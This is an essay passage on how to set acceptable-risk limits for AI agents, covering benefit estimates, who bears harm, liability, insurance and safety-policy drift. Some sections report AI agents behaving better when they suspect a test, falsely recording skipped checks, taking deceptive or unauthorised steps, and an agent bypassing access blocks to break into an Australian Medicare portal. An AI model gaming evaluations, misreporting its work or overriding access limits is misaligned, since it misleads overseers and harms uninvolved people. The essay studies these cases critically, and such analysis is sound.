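Outside reviewers often see little more than the public does. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

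### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. METR (2026) thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Opus 4.6. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident of this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

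Suppose the renewal agent sometimes skips a slow check of the patient's allergies and records it as done. It does this in one in 1,000 renewals normally, but in only one in 10,000 when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of test cases. Testers would then measure a rate of about one in 5,300, less than a fifth of the true figure. Such behaviour is plausible, since METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish them or appear to finish them. Suspecting a test should have less effect on accidental errors, such as misreading a dose.

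Developers can also search records of ordinary use, where an agent has less reason to suspect a test, but the records help only if developers notice what is in them. thezvi describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

### Even speed is hard to measure

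The pace of AI research should be easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

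Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

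In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from METR's tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve.

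### What the benefits are worth

Users can describe the benefits of AI tools, but their estimates vary with the measure used. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about what AI tools did for them. The median respondent said the tools made tasks three times faster. On three questions about the value of the work they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI.

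Part of the difference comes from people using AI for work they would not otherwise have bothered with. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken her much longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important to her project.

This difference affects any limit that rises with benefit. Tripling speed is a gain of 200%, while the answers about value imply gains of 40% to 100%, a fifth to a half as much. If the $80 per patient came from questions about speed and overstated the benefit in the same proportion, the true figure would be $16 to $40. The net-benefit test would then allow between 1.6 and four deaths a year, and the renewal agent would fail it.

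Even the lower answers may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average, enough to make a 20% loss look like a 20% saving. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

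Experiments have the opposite bias, because they understate the benefit if the people who gain most refuse to take part. METR said in February 2026 that more developers were refusing because they did not want to work without AI (quoted in Conffab, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR also found it hard to record the time spent on each task when a developer ran several agents at once. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay (METR, 2026).

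The median respondent in METR's survey also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the value of their employees' work. It suggests a version in which some respondents actually lose access for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

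*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Eighty percent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the proportion of large organisations using agents at scale had risen from 27% to 40%.

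The benefits may be real even though profits are flat. Competition may force employers to pass them on to customers as lower prices, or employees may spend the time they save on work that has not paid off yet. Respondents were also reporting impressions rather than audited figures. But if a developer multiplied its number of users by the gains they reported, the total would include benefits that most of the users' employers could not find in their profits.

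National statistics are even less help. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure the extra demand created by spending on data centres and by richer shareholders. Most of that demand would exist even if the models were useless, so the figures don't measure the benefit of AI. Furman leaves out productivity gains and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, likewise find that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far.

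Neither finding is much help in assessing one agent. At $80 million a year, the renewal agent's benefit would be about 0.0002% of American output, far too little to show up in national figures. Its developer could measure the benefit directly by giving the agent to a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics and comparing the hours that patients and staff in each half spent on renewals. Measuring the benefit of a general-purpose agent is harder because its users do thousands of different things with it, and measuring the benefit to the world of keeping one company at the frontier is harder still.

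### If the risk is wrong by a factor of ten

The table shows what happens to the renewal agent if its estimated risk is too low or too high by a factor of ten. The ordinary errors and the chance of the database fault both change by that factor, and the number of lives the pharmacist's check saves changes with them.

| Rule | As estimated: 4.1 deaths | Ten times higher: 41 deaths | Ten times lower: 0.41 deaths |
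|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit (8 deaths) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Net benefit, benefit doubled (16 deaths) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starr's cube, benefit doubled (64 deaths) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| British upper limit on individual risk (100 in a million) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pharmacist's check, disproportion factor of 3 | Required | Required | Not required |
| Extended societal limit (1 in 100,000) | Fail | Fail | Just passes |
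| Human baseline (10 deaths) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fixed limit (1 in a million) | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only two verdicts stay the same throughout, both because the limits are so loose. With 41 deaths and the doubled benefit, the cubic rule allows an agent that does $410 million of harm for $160 million of benefit. The British upper limit would allow 100 deaths a year among these patients, ten times as many as human practice causes. That limit was meant to be used together with ALARP. In the middle column, the check would save ten lives for $20 million, so the developer would have to pay for it even on a plain comparison of cost and benefit.

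Much smaller errors can reverse the other verdicts. The agent fails the net-benefit test if its true risk is just under twice the estimate, and it fails the human-baseline test at about 2.4 times the estimate. The net-benefit test is also sensitive to errors in the estimated benefit. If the risk is 40% higher than estimated and the benefit is 30% lower, the agent causes 5.7 deaths against a limit of 5.6. The baseline rule doesn't depend on the benefit estimate, but it requires a reliable count of the deaths caused by human practice, which many clinics would not have.

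A regulator could require a tenfold safety margin, so that the agent would beat the human baseline only if its expected deaths were below one a year. It would fail, and if the original estimate was right, rejecting the agent would lead to about six more deaths a year. The decision then depends on how likely the estimate is to be badly wrong. Suppose the estimate is either correct or ten times too low. On average, the agent saves lives compared with human practice only if the chance of a tenfold underestimate is below about 16%, and it passes the net-benefit test only if that chance is below about 11%.

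Those percentages assume that the agent stays in use for the whole year regardless of how many people it kills. If it were killing 40 patients a year through ordinary errors, more than three would die each month instead of one every three months, and a regulator who investigated each death could withdraw the agent within a few months. The database fault, however, might kill 1,000 people without warning.

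## Who bears the harm and who takes the gain

The renewal agent put at risk the same patients whose time it saved. Many agents benefit some people and put others at risk. Suppose an agent that compares loans saves each of its ten million users $90 a year. It also exposes the financial records of 100,000 people who never use it to a possible leak, at an expected cost of $50 each. The benefits total $900 million and the expected harms $5 million, so the agent passes the net-benefit test even though it leaves all 100,000 non-users worse off.

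The net-benefit test requires only that total benefit exceed total expected harm, so a system can pass even if some people face expected harm and get no benefit. A limit that rises with total benefit makes their position worse, because the permitted harm to non-users grows when users gain more. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more than it loses, but the neighbours bear all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the gain.

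### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists' standard answer comes from Nicholas Kaldor, who proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners but made bread cheaper. The loan agent passes this test because its users could hand over $5 million and keep $895 million.

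Analysts apply the test by estimating how much money would leave each person as well off as before. Shrader-Frechette illustrates this with a university that doubles its parking fees to build a garage. One student values the change at $100, while another, who lives on savings and has a long drive, counts it as a $200 loss. Three students like the first would outweigh one like the second. Poor people will usually accept less money for the same danger, so putting risks on them looks cheaper under the test.

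The best defence of requiring only that winners could compensate losers is in Railton's *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare* (1990). It argues that if governments use this test for many decisions, and gains and losses fall at random, nearly everyone should gain overall over time. For example, someone with an even chance of gaining $300 or losing $100 from each of 20 policies can expect to gain $2,000, and has less than a 1% chance of a net loss.

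Railton doubts that losses fall at random. There is a specific reason to share that doubt about agents, because heavy users gain repeatedly, while people who don't use them may lose every time. Someone who loses from all 20 policies is $2,000 poorer. Railton would still do the calculation, but he wants analysts to report the costs and benefits for each group, so that a regulator sees the 100,000 losers as well as the total.

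A change can also pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off, as Lozada (2021) shows. Suppose Ann drinks only tea, Ben drinks only coffee, and each has five packets of their favourite. A change raises the supply to six packets of each drink, but leaves Ann and Ben with four packets they like and two they don't. Both are worse off, but the change passes because somebody could redistribute the packets and give each of them six packets of their favourite.

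*Formulation of Objectives*, a chapter of a 1969 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel, said there was "no agreed-upon algebra" for subtracting one group's losses from another's gains. It added that people only slightly or remotely affected by a technology often have no influential spokesman, even when there are a great many of them.

### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

A total hides these differences, so in 2007 Hermansson and Hansson proposed sorting people into three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it, and those who decide on it. One person can have more than one role. The model comes with seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply to a new kind of nuclear power station:

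1. How much do the people exposed benefit from the risk?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people exposed decide on the risk themselves?
5. Do they have all the relevant information about it?
6. Are there people exposed who cannot be informed or included?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

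The table applies the three roles to a shop's customer-service agent that can read customers' records and issue refunds.

| Group | What it may gain | What it may lose | Its part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Sales | Lawsuits and reputation | Decides on release and built-in safeguards |
| The shop | Lower wage costs | Mistaken refunds, angry customers | Decides what the agent may do |
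| The employee who supervises it | Less routine work | Blame for its errors, perhaps her job | Can stop some actions |
| Customers whose data or money it handles | Faster service, perhaps lower prices | Privacy and money | Usually none |
| Former call-centre staff | Slightly cheaper goods | Wages | Usually none |
| Later generations | Wealth and knowledge | Any lasting damage | None |

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) includes a step for finding ethically problematic combinations of roles. Two stand out here. The customers and former staff are exposed to the risk without having a say in the decision, and the developer and the shop make that decision and profit from it. These combinations don't prove that the decision is wrong. A surgeon also earns money from operations that endanger other people, but her patients agree to the danger and get the treatment.

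Later generations can't be asked whether they accept the risk, although they may have more to gain or lose than anyone else. Analysts also often give their interests less weight by discounting. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts about one-nineteenth as much as a death today. Railton accepts discounting future money but warns that discounting future welfare itself can lead analysts to mismeasure it.

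The model gives no weights, so it doesn't determine whether a shop should use the agent. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that the answer to the fairness question depends on one's moral theory. The other questions are mostly factual, and a developer could answer them before release.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database,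 the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

The known losses were small. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Some of Services Australia's files were no longer confidential, and its staff spent days investigating and making repairs. Patients had no known loss, but their risk may have been larger than the outcome suggests, because the agent could run commands on the server.

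| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
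| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator find out |

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after its own staff recorded it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this took "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported for the technology news site IT Pro. After OpenAI told the government, the news took another nine days to reach his office.

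OpenAI decided to run the agent and received any benefit from it. The agency and its patients gained nothing obvious, had no say in the decision, and knew nothing about the run for nearly three months. The agency had in effect refused permission, since its site blocked the agent.

The benefits of AI didn't depend on the break-in. OpenAI could presumably have kept nearly all the value of the run by using an agent that stopped when a website blocked it. If we compare only total benefits and harms, we overlook this, and the breach hardly matters because almost any estimate of AI's benefits would outweigh a few exposed files.

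### Call-centre workers

Agents can also harm people when they work as intended. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with an agent that answers customers well, the staff lose their wages while the company and its customers benefit.

A hypothetical case shows how the compensation test applies to such losses. An agent that costs $10,000 a year replaces a clerk who earned $30,000, so the firm saves $20,000 a year. The clerk is out of work for six months and then finds a job at $24,000. She loses $18,000 in the first year and $6,000 in each later year. The firm's saving is larger than her loss every year, so the change passes the test. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to 100,000 customers, each gains 20 cents a year.

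Safety regulators rarely count lost wages as a harm. If they had counted them and given every displaced worker a veto, they would have blocked most labour-saving inventions, including ones that made later workers much richer. This objection to a veto doesn't apply to compensating displaced workers. In 1962 the US Congress set up Trade Adjustment Assistance to support and retrain workers who lost their jobs to imports, so that they would share in the gains from trade. In July 2022 it let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse, although the gains from trade continued.

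Workers who keep their jobs may benefit. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced workers improved most. But higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay, and the employer may need fewer people to answer the same number of calls.

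### Who has gained so far

Developers have probably captured only a small part of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI seems to be following a similar pattern. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The leading developers' American revenue was about $7 billion. The $97 billion estimate is based on how much people would want to be paid to give up the tools for a month, an average of $98.

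These figures support the claim that the benefits are widespread, but they measure gains to users. A non-user whose bank details leak gets no share of the $97 billion unless AI lowers the price of something she buys. Even then, she may save $5 a year while bearing an expected loss of $50.

### Consent and compensation

The simplest remedy, asking everyone at risk for permission, would give each person a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, any resident of a town could then stop everyone else from driving there. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, likewise says that ruling out all imposed risks would bring human life to a standstill. People would also have an incentive to hold out. If the loan agent needed all 100,000 non-users to agree, the last one to sign could demand far more than $50,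 because the whole $895 million would depend on her signature.

Consent is more practical where an agent deals with a limited number of identifiable people or organisations. A shop can ask its staff, and a website's owner can tell agents to keep out. Respecting that refusal is a small burden, and the Medicare agent would have done no harm if it had respected it.

Railton describes avoiding the holdout problem by going ahead without permission and paying afterwards for the measured harm. Governments do something similar when they take land for a road and pay its market value. Railton warns that finding and paying every victim would be extremely cumbersome. It would be even harder with agents, because people can't claim for a leak they don't know about. The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI reviewed its own records. Paying afterwards also can't compensate anyone an agent kills.

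### What the law would make a developer pay

Courts already make some people pay for the risks they impose. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone who skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

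Suppose a $50,000 check would prevent a 1% chance of a $2 million leak. The expected loss is $20,000, less than the price of the check, so a developer that skips it isn't negligent, and the victims bear the whole $2 million if the leak happens. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to spend up to $200,000 on prevention, so the check would be required. Negligence law leaves victims to bear any harm that would cost too much to prevent, and many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The call-centre clerk has no claim at all, because losing work to a cheaper competitor isn't a legal wrong.

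Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay even if they took reasonable care. The developer might still skip the $50,000 check, but it would have to pay the $2 million if the leak happened. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of an activity people undertake. If each task an agent runs earns its developer $1 and does $1.50 of harm despite reasonable care, the developer will run as many tasks as it can under negligence law, but it would stop under strict liability because it would lose 50 cents on each.

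A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, though not for lost jobs.

American law has at times let an activity's usefulness weaken strict liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, listed six factors for deciding whether an activity was dangerous enough for strict liability. One was the activity's value to the community, so a town that depended on making cement might treat cement plants as normal despite their harmful dust. The third edition dropped this factor. That seems right, because strict liability doesn't ban an activity, and a very valuable one should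 earn enough to compensate its victims, who would otherwise be subsidising everyone else.

The case for softening liability is stronger when the developer receives only a small share of the benefit. An agent might produce $1 billion in benefits, of which the developer receives $200 million, and cause $300 million in harm. Under full liability, the developer would lose $100 million and withdraw the agent, even though its benefits exceed its harm by $700 million. But users gain $800 million, so the developer could charge them more, or the government could subsidize the agent. Either would keep the agent in use without leaving victims to bear the losses. In 1957, Congress instead capped the nuclear power industry's liability for an accident. The cap is now roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to deal with any harm above it.

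### Insurance

No liability rule can make a developer pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference, and the premium would give the developer a reason to reduce the risk.

Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI claims from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a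 mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

This danger of copies failing together also makes societal risk important. Insurers also avoid risks they have too little data to price, and some specialist firms do sell cover for AI errors, so an exclusion doesn't prove that agents are dangerous. But if a small firm uses an agent without cover, there may be nobody who can compensate customers harmed by its mistakes.

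### Counting only the benefits that reach the people exposed

Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the 1978 survey on acceptable risk, proposed a rule that builds compensation into the decision. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), he calls a technology's risk acceptable if the benefits outweigh the risks "for every member of society". In the earlier notation, *bᵢ* must exceed *hᵢ* for each person. As in the Dutch formula for individual risk, gains to other people cannot make up for a shortfall.

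Fischhoff doesn't give each person a veto. His procedure has three stages:

- **Screening** removes risks so small that people would want nothing in return for them.
- **Balancing** compares each remaining person's risks with their benefits. A representative panel of citizens, working more like a jury than an opinion poll, sets the general standard, and experts apply it. The standard has to satisfy people with reasonable attitudes to risk but not those at the extremes.
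- **Adjusting** deals with matters the balance leaves out. A regulator might demand more compensation in poor areas, where residents would otherwise accept less, or require further safety measures that are cheap for the risk they remove.

If a technology endangers people who don't naturally benefit from it, its owners can pay them. The loan agent would fail until its developer reduced the risk or gave each non-user at least $50. That would cost $5 million, less than 1% of the users' gain. If the developer said it couldn't raise $5 million from a $900 million benefit, that would be a reason to doubt the $900 million figure. Doubling the users' gains wouldn't change the risk the agent could impose on non-users.

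The main weakness is that the developer may claim broad benefits. Fischhoff counts indirect ones, such as slightly lower taxes or a smaller chance of unemployment for people on the other side of the state. An AI company could say that every Australian gains from AI in general, so Medicare patients had already been compensated. A regulator could prevent this by counting only benefits that would disappear if the company removed the risk. An agent that respects access blocks would still deliver the general benefits of AI, so those benefits couldn't justify a break-in.

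### Vaccines and roads

Most vaccines pass a rule requiring every exposed person to gain, though critics may object that such a rule would block vaccines and roads. A child who gets the measles vaccine takes a tiny risk and avoids a much larger one, so her expected benefit is positive even though a few children have serious reactions.

Rubella vaccine is a harder case, because the disease is usually mild in boys and doctors vaccinate them largely to protect unborn babies. Fischhoff's rule could still permit it if the risk to boys were small enough to screen out, or if the panel allowed for people's willingness to accept small risks for others. The United States also compensates people injured by vaccines, without requiring proof of fault, and funds the payments with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

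A new motorway is less likely to pass Fischhoff's rule without changes. Someone who lives beside it and doesn't drive gets noise and fumes, and the faster deliveries and ambulances may not make up for them. But the government wouldn't need her permission, and it could build a noise barrier, move the route or pay her. So the objection defeats a rule that requires consent, but Fischhoff's rule would mainly make some roads more expensive.

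Requiring compensation would still block some worthwhile projects. If an agent worth $60 million did $2 of harm to each of ten million people, and finding and paying each person cost another $5, compensation would cost $70 million. Refusing the agent would give up a net benefit of $40 million to avoid $2 losses. Screening would solve this if the panel thought $2 too little to matter.

The economist Kip Viscusi makes a more basic objection in *Risk Equity*, arguing that concern about high risks to particular individuals leads to inefficient policies, and that equalising the cost per life saved would save more lives. For example, $10 million might remove either a 1-in-1,000 risk for 100 neighbours of a factory, saving an expected 0.1 lives, or a 1-in-100,000 risk for a million people, saving an expected ten.

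Viscusi is right about where the $10 million should go. But at $10 million per statistical death, each neighbour's risk is valued at $10,000, so the factory could compensate all 100 neighbours for another $1 million. That would be much cheaper than removing the risk, provided the neighbours, or a panel judging on their behalf, thought the money was enough.

Money can't compensate people for the risk that everyone dies, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Any compensation would have to come from the benefits of success, which would differ greatly from person to person. If superintelligence would give each survivor 20 extra years, then by Bostrom's formula someone with five years left could accept up to an 80% chance of death, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. An average over the population would fall between those figures, but a rule that protects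 every exposed person would require a limit no higher than 25%.

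## How a limit tied to benefit drifts upward

A limit set this year will apply next year to agents that do more and that people rely on more. Upward drift is a rise over time in the risk people actually tolerate, without anyone having decided on that rise. Suppose a regulator lets agents create a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and lets that limit rise in proportion to their benefit. If the benefit doubles every year, the limit will be 0.2% in the second year and 3.2% in the sixth. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those six years is about 6.2%, compared with 0.6% under a constant limit. By the tenth year, the limit would be 51% for that year alone.

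An equal rise in benefit justifies a rise in risk only when the gains are small, so supporters can't defend the rule for large gains by saying that it is working as intended. In the earlier derivation based on the value of a year of life, a tenfold rise in consumption was 900 times as large a gain as a 1% rise, but it justified less than 170 times the risk. The people who approved the rule were also thinking about a 0.1% chance, and nobody had to ask them whether they would accept 3.2%.

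### Dependence and moving baselines

The agent that renews prescriptions was worth $80 million a year compared with leaving the work to doctors and pharmacists, so its limit was eight deaths a year. Suppose that after three years the clinics have let those staff go, and switching the agent off would cause $120 million of disruption on top of the lost $80 million. If the developer reports the benefit as $200 million, the limit rises to 20 deaths a year, although the agent does the same work as before.

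The disruption is a good reason not to switch the agent off overnight. But it would happen only once, and the clinics could reduce it by phasing the agent out, so it isn't a yearly benefit of the agent. Counting it as one also rewards a developer for making its product hard to leave.

A limit based on rivals' models can rise even if nobody depends on those models. Suppose two developers take turns releasing agents, and each may add up to 10% to the risk of the other's latest one. After 24 releases, the permitted risk is almost ten times what it was at the start, even though no release added more than 10%. A baseline with a fixed date doesn't drift like this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared a model's help with weapons to what an attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still uses a world with only 2023's AI models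 as the comparison for novel weapons.

### Estimates by people who want to launch

A benefit-scaled limit depends on two estimates, and the developer usually makes both. If the developer reports twice the true benefit and half the true risk, it can do four times as much harm as the regulator intended. These errors can occur even if nobody lies. Suppose a dangerous agent has a 20% chance of passing an assessment. If staff expect it to pass and redo a failed assessment up to twice, its chance of passing rises to 49%.

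When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

### When nothing goes wrong

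Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. For 24 flights, that is about one in eight.

By the same formula, an agent that completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure could still fail once in 333 tasks. If its owner gave it a million tasks, it might fail 3,000 times. The count also has to restart when the developer changes the model or users give it a different kind of work.

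In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA interpreted damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. Engineers found such damage after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged that the joint still had a margin of safety, and NASA kept flying the shuttle. When boosters came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed on Challenger, and all seven crew members died.

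Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each decision was a small step from the last, so for years nobody had to face the larger question of whether to fly with joints that didn't work as designed.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more general process in 1997. Every day, managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort. Nobody sees how close an accident is until one happens, so working practices gradually move towards the boundary of safe operation. Extra safeguards can hide this movement. If four safeguards stand between an error and an accident, removing one usually has no visible effect.

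Something similar happened at Anthropic by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced 133 million exchanges.

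Anthropic later had one of its models search the exchanges. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But a safeguard had been missing for eleven months, and no incident had revealed it. Anthropic now considered it more likely that it had other gaps it didn't know about.

### ALARP in reverse

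A company can also reverse ALARP reasoning to justify removing a safeguard. Suppose a monitor costs $30 million a year to run and prevents $4 million of harm. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company must run the monitor, because $30 million is less than $40 million. A year later, a manager leaves out the factor of ten and argues that scrapping the monitor would save $30 million and add only $4 million of harm. British safety specialists call this "reverse ALARP", and HSE does not accept it.

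A growing benefit can have the same effect even if the company keeps the factor. In the earlier comparison of two agents, the one earning $100 million a year had to have a person approve each payment, and the one earning $1 billion did not. If a single agent's earnings grow from $100 million to $1 billion a year, its developer can argue that the approvals are no longer reasonably practicable.

That argument works only if profit has grown faster than harm. If the agent earns ten times as much because it makes ten times as many payments, the approvals probably prevent about ten times as much harm, so the developer must keep them.

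A company or regulator may also relax a precaution without deciding to tolerate more risk, because the danger has turned out to be smaller than it feared. The US National Institutes of Health did this from the late 1970s, when it loosened its rules on combining DNA from different organisms as scientists gathered evidence that most such experiments were safer than they had thought.

### Anthropic's promise to keep risk acceptable

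Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". If Anthropic could not put in place the required protections or equally good temporary ones, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was adequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise.

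| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | No training or release unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | A public explanation of whether benefits justify the risks |
| When Anthropic weighs benefits | When it writes its safeguard standards | In every risk report, every three to six months |
| Protection against theft by states | A requirement once models could dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation to the whole industry |
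| A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In force | Still in force |

The second row matters most for a limit tied to benefit. Under the old policy, Anthropic weighed benefits when it wrote the rules, and later growth in benefits did not loosen a requirement unless the company rewrote it. Under the new policy, growth in benefits can affect every decision.

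Anthropic's main reason was that it could not control the overall risk while rivals pressed ahead. The company also said in its announcement that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own. It cited a RAND report which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

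Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, potentially lasting years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low, but couldn't show it was high either, and he expected outsiders to see a pause on such evidence as a false alarm.

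Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. If a company must stop when it finds a model dangerous, its staff have a strong reason not to find it dangerous. A firm limit may therefore keep the acceptable risk from rising but put more pressure on staff to underestimate the actual risk. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing, but he considers the new policy an improvement rather than a regrettable necessity.

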